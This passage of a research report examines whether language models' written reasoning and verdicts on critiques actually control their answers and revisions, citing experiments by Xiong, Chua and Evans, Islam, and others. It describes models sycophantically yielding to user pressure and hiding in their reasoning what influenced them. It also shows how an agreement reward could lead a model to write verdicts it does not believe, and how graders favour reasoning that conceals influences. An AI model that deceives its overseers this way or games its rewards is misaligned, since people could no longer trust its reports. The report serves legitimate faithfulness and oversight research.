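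The nearest published experiment, in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025), edited conclusions rather than verdicts. The researchers took the long reasoning that models had written before answering multiple-choice questions and gave it a different conclusion. They either added only a sentence stating that another option was correct or had GPT-4o-mini write a plausible justification for that option. The questions covered graduate-level science, from GPQA, and global facts, from MMLU. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the new conclusion, averaged over both kinds of edit and two ways of producing the answer.

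| Model | Last stage of reasoning training | GPQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 39.7% | 78.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 43.5% | 57.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 46.4% | 64.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 40.8% | 81.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 19.5% | 13.4% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | Reinforcement learning | 29.9% | 49.6% |

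The models would sometimes have chosen the new option anyway, so these figures are upper limits on the edit's influence. On the harder questions, the conclusion controlled the answer less than half the time in every model.

Ignoring the edit was often reasonable, because the rest of the reasoning still pointed to the original option. Xiong and colleagues note that departing from a wrong conclusion can make the answer more accurate. When free to explain its answer, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B followed a conclusion given without reasons on 17.4 percent of the GPQA questions and one given with reasons on 42.8 percent. The two smallest models followed conclusions more often when they came without reasons.

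A conclusion usually had less control over the answer when the model wrote more text before answering. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B followed a bare conclusion on 76.8 percent of the GPQA questions when it had to answer immediately, but on only 23.1 percent when it could explain itself first. A model that starts its revision by discussing the critique again may depart from its verdict in the same way.

Islam and colleagues took cases in which a model had given in to all five forms of pressure, and replaced all the reasoning it wrote under pressure with the correct reasoning it had written beforehand. The user's assertion stayed in the prompt, and the model wrote only a final answer. The answer became correct again in 79.2 percent of the cases with mathematical questions, but in only 31.4 percent of those with yes-or-no questions about pathology slides.

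The original reasoning presumably ended by naming its answer, so some of the models may just have copied it. The experiment therefore can't separate the influence of the steps from that of the conclusion. The difference between the subjects still suggests that written reasoning controls an answer better when the model derives it step by step than when it depends on how the model reads an image. The experiment covered only three of the five models, because the other two don't let users supply the reasoning.

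None of these experiments swaps a verdict that the model was trained to give on a critique. The four-arm experiment described earlier has three arms with verdicts, and running the swap test on them would show whether training or rewarding the verdict gives it more control over the revision.

### Corrupting the reasons

A researcher can test whether the reasons produce the verdict by altering them and letting the model write the verdict. Suppose a critic claims that 17 × 4 is 78, and the model's reasons correctly give 68. The researcher changes the 68 to 78. The model may notice the error, correct it and still reject the critique, or it may adopt the error and accept the critique. In both cases, the verdict depends on the reasons. But if the model ignores the change and rejects the critique as before, it isn't using that step.

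Xiong and colleagues inserted a step partway through each model's reasoning that restated the answer options with an error, for example with every option shifted by one letter. A model passed if it openly corrected the step and kept its conclusion, or if it followed the step and changed its conclusion to match. The six models passed 45.5 to 58.1 percent of the time on GPQA and 49.2 to 68.2 percent on MMLU. In many of the failures, the conclusion did not reflect the reasoning just before it.

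The form of the inserted step also mattered. On GPQA, QwQ-32B passed 40.4 percent of the tests with shifted letters when the step looked like a continuation of the argument, and 68.8 percent when it looked like a decision to go back and check. Reasons for a verdict might therefore have more influence if the model writes them as a fresh check of the critic's claim. This is a guess, because relabelled options are artificial errors and no critic was involved.

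A model can also reason its way to one answer and give another. In one of Chang and Geng's examples, a user suggested that the answer to a sum was 50. Llama 3.3 70B worked out that 20 + 25 = 45 and then answered 50, giving alignment with the suggestion as its reason. When the auditor pointed out the contradiction, the model answered 45.

### What the reasons leave out

Llama wrote down why it gave the wrong answer, but models often don't. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They collected the cases in which the cue made a model switch its answer, and another model judged whether the written reasoning admitted this. The reasoning had to show that the professor's opinion had changed the answer, and merely repeating the opinion didn't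 count.

DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, mentioned the professor's influence in 59 percent of these cases. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base, did so in 7 percent. When the cue was a long argument for one option, which is closer to a detailed critique, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the argument's influence 34 percent of the time, and the best ordinary model did so 2 percent of the time. When the user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", hardly any model mentioned that the reply had changed its answer.

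That last cue is the bare objection from the start of this report. If a model gives in to it and writes "Valid: on rereading, the second step is wrong", its stated reasons may omit the most important cause of the verdict. Corrupting the reasons wouldn't reveal this, because incomplete reasons could still have some influence on the verdict.

The near-zero figure comes from models of 2024 and early 2025. It also includes some cases where there was nothing to admit, because models switch answers 1 to 5 percent of the time for no particular reason. The newer models that Islam and colleagues tested sometimes deferred openly. When GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in to the user in their reasoning, they most often began to do so where they referred to the user's belief. This is a weak sign of progress, because human annotators agreed only moderately on where the models began to give in.

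### Changing the facts behind a verdict

Researchers can also leave the written reasons alone and change the facts they cite. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) proposes such a test for systems that decide whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. A system is self-faithful if changing its pivotal conditions, the ones it names as deciding the outcome, always changes its decision. For example, if it rejects a patient because the trial only takes people with stage IV cancer, it should accept the same patient once the record shows stage IV.

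The researchers edited patient records so that the stated grounds for rejection no longer applied, then asked matching systems built on language models to decide again. The systems reversed only 26.6 to 65.0 percent of their decisions, depending on the system. Asking one of them to list what would have to change raised its rate from 48.9 to 57.7 percent. A clinician who checked a sample found about 80 percent of the edits valid. If the invalid edits never caused a reversal, even a system that always followed its stated reasons would reverse only about 80 percent of its decisions. The best systems are therefore closer to the limit than they appear, but the worst is still far below it. The tests covered only rejected patients.

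The same test would work for critiques. If a model rejects the complaint about an empty list because the caller returns early, the researcher can delete the early return and present the same complaint in a new session. The model should now accept it. The researcher can also change something the model's reasons don't mention, such as the critic's tone or claimed expertise, and check that the verdict stays the same. Chua and Evans' results suggest that many models would fail this second check.

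A reversal shows that the verdict depends on the fact in question, but not that the model reached the verdict through the reasons it wrote. A model that ignored those reasons and solved the whole problem again would also notice the missing line.

### Verdicts written after the revision

Another test gives a model the same drafts and critiques in two formats, one with the verdict before the revision and one with it after. When the verdict comes last, as with the marks in PEAR, its agreement with the revision measures only how well the model describes what it has already done. If the model in the invented example also matched its action 95 times out of 100 when it wrote the verdict last, its agreement in the verdict-first format would not be evidence that the verdict controls the revision.

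The researcher should also compare the revisions in the two formats. If the model changes the same drafts in both, stating the verdict first has had no effect. If it changes different drafts, the cause may be the verdict or the extra reasoning, which had a large effect in Lee's experiments. A third format, with the same amount of reasoning before the revision but no verdict, would separate the two effects.

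Models are good at justifying an answer that has already been written. In one of Xiong and colleagues' examples, a survey question about Tunisia had four percentages to choose from, and the edited reasoning ended by naming 39 percent. When QwQ-32B had to answer at once, it chose 39 percent and then explained that the other options were inconsistent with the data. When it could explain first, it chose 24 percent and ruled out 39 percent for the same reason.

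Chang and Geng describe a similar case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that a house cost $9,500 more than the buyer's budget. The auditor politely asked whether a hint of $11,403 meant that a setup fee was missing. The model then assumed a fee that the problem never mentioned and changed its answer to $11,403. Its reasons, its agreement with the auditor and its revision were consistent with one another, but the hint had determined all three.

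Chua and Evans tested this more directly by planting an answer the model wouldn't normally give in its own earlier turn and asking it to reconsider. When the planted answer swayed the final choice, the Qwen model acknowledged this in its reasoning in 10 percent of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 6 percent and the Gemini model in none. A researcher could test verdicts the same way, by planting a revision that the model didn't write and asking whether the critique was valid. If the verdict changes to match the planted revision, it describes the text in front of the model rather than how the model judged the critique.

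### Rewarding agreement

Rewarding the model when its verdict and action agree would remove the five mismatches in the invented example, but it might not change the 12. The model can earn the reward by deciding what to do in its usual way and then writing a verdict that matches, which would make its behaviour consistent without the verdict affecting the revision.

The reward could even make the verdicts worse. Suppose a right verdict earns v and agreement earns w, and the model is going to revise whatever it writes. It thinks that the critique is invalid with probability q. Writing "invalid" earns vq on average, because the verdict won't match the revision. Writing "valid" earns v(1 − q) + w. The model therefore does better by writing "valid" whenever

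w > v(2q − 1)

With v = 1 and q = 0.8, a model that is fairly sure the critique is wrong would still call it valid so that its verdict matches the revision, if agreement is worth more than 0.6. Training might instead teach the model to keep its draft, as the trainer wants, but a one-word verdict is easier to change than the habit of revising.

A trainer could strengthen the link from verdict to revision by inserting a random verdict, accept or reject, and rewarding the model for acting on it. This would raise the swap test score by design, but it would also train the model to act on verdicts that its own reasons contradict. None of the experiments above tested this method.

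### What a binding verdict guarantees

A binding verdict doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, because a program restores the draft after every rejection. In the invented example, every draft would stay unchanged when the researcher forces a rejection, and 55 would change when the researcher forces an acceptance. The verdict's influence would therefore rise from 0.12 to 0.55, but no further, because the program acts only on rejections. Final answers would barely improve, since the program would restore only the two drafts that the model had changed after rejecting the critique.

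In the clinical-trial system in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, a language model translates the trial's requirements and the patient's record into logical formulas. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then makes the decision and finds the smallest change that would reverse it. Changing the pivotal conditions in the formulas is guaranteed to reverse the decision, but the guarantee doesn't cover errors the language model makes in translation.

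The researchers traced the cause of each of the system's 59 disagreements with the reference labels, out of 363 cases. In 31, the system had filled in missing information differently, and in 10 the language model had misread the text. The rest came from labels with a broader meaning, criteria that nobody could check from a patient's record, and one incomplete input. None came from the solver. Similarly, a program that made the revision follow the model's verdict on a critique would apply the verdict without error, but the model could still base the verdict on the critic's tone or make up reasons to fit it.

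When a claim can be checked, a program can also help ensure that the verdict follows from the reasons. Instead of arguing that a function handles an empty list, the model could write a test that calls the function with one, and the program could accept the critique only if the test fails. The test result then determines the verdict, although the model still chooses what to test. Most complaints about an essay or a plan can't be tested this way.

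A trainer might also want to reward good reasons directly, for instance by having a model grade them, but this could make the reasons more convincing and less honest. Chua and Evans compared pairs of responses that gave the same answer, where one admitted the influence of a cue and the other hid it. They used GPT-4o as a stand-in for the grading models that companies use in training. Among the pairs that it didn't score equally, GPT-4o gave the higher score to the response that hid the influence 63 to 71 percent of the time. A verdict reward avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the reasons.

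Rewarding only the outcome has a different drawback, which is that it may make a model's answers depend less on the conclusion it writes down. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, Skywork-OR1-32B, which its developers made from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by reinforcement learning, followed the edited conclusions less often than the original model, by 10.9 points on GPQA and 32.1 on MMLU. Chua and Evans suspect that rewarding only the outcome also helps explain why reasoning models mention more of what influences them, so reinforcement learning may make a model's reasoning more informative about those influences even as it weakens the link between conclusion and answer. Xiong and colleagues' result comes from one pair of models and involved no critiques, but it is a good reason to run the swap test before and after the reinforcement stage of verdict training.
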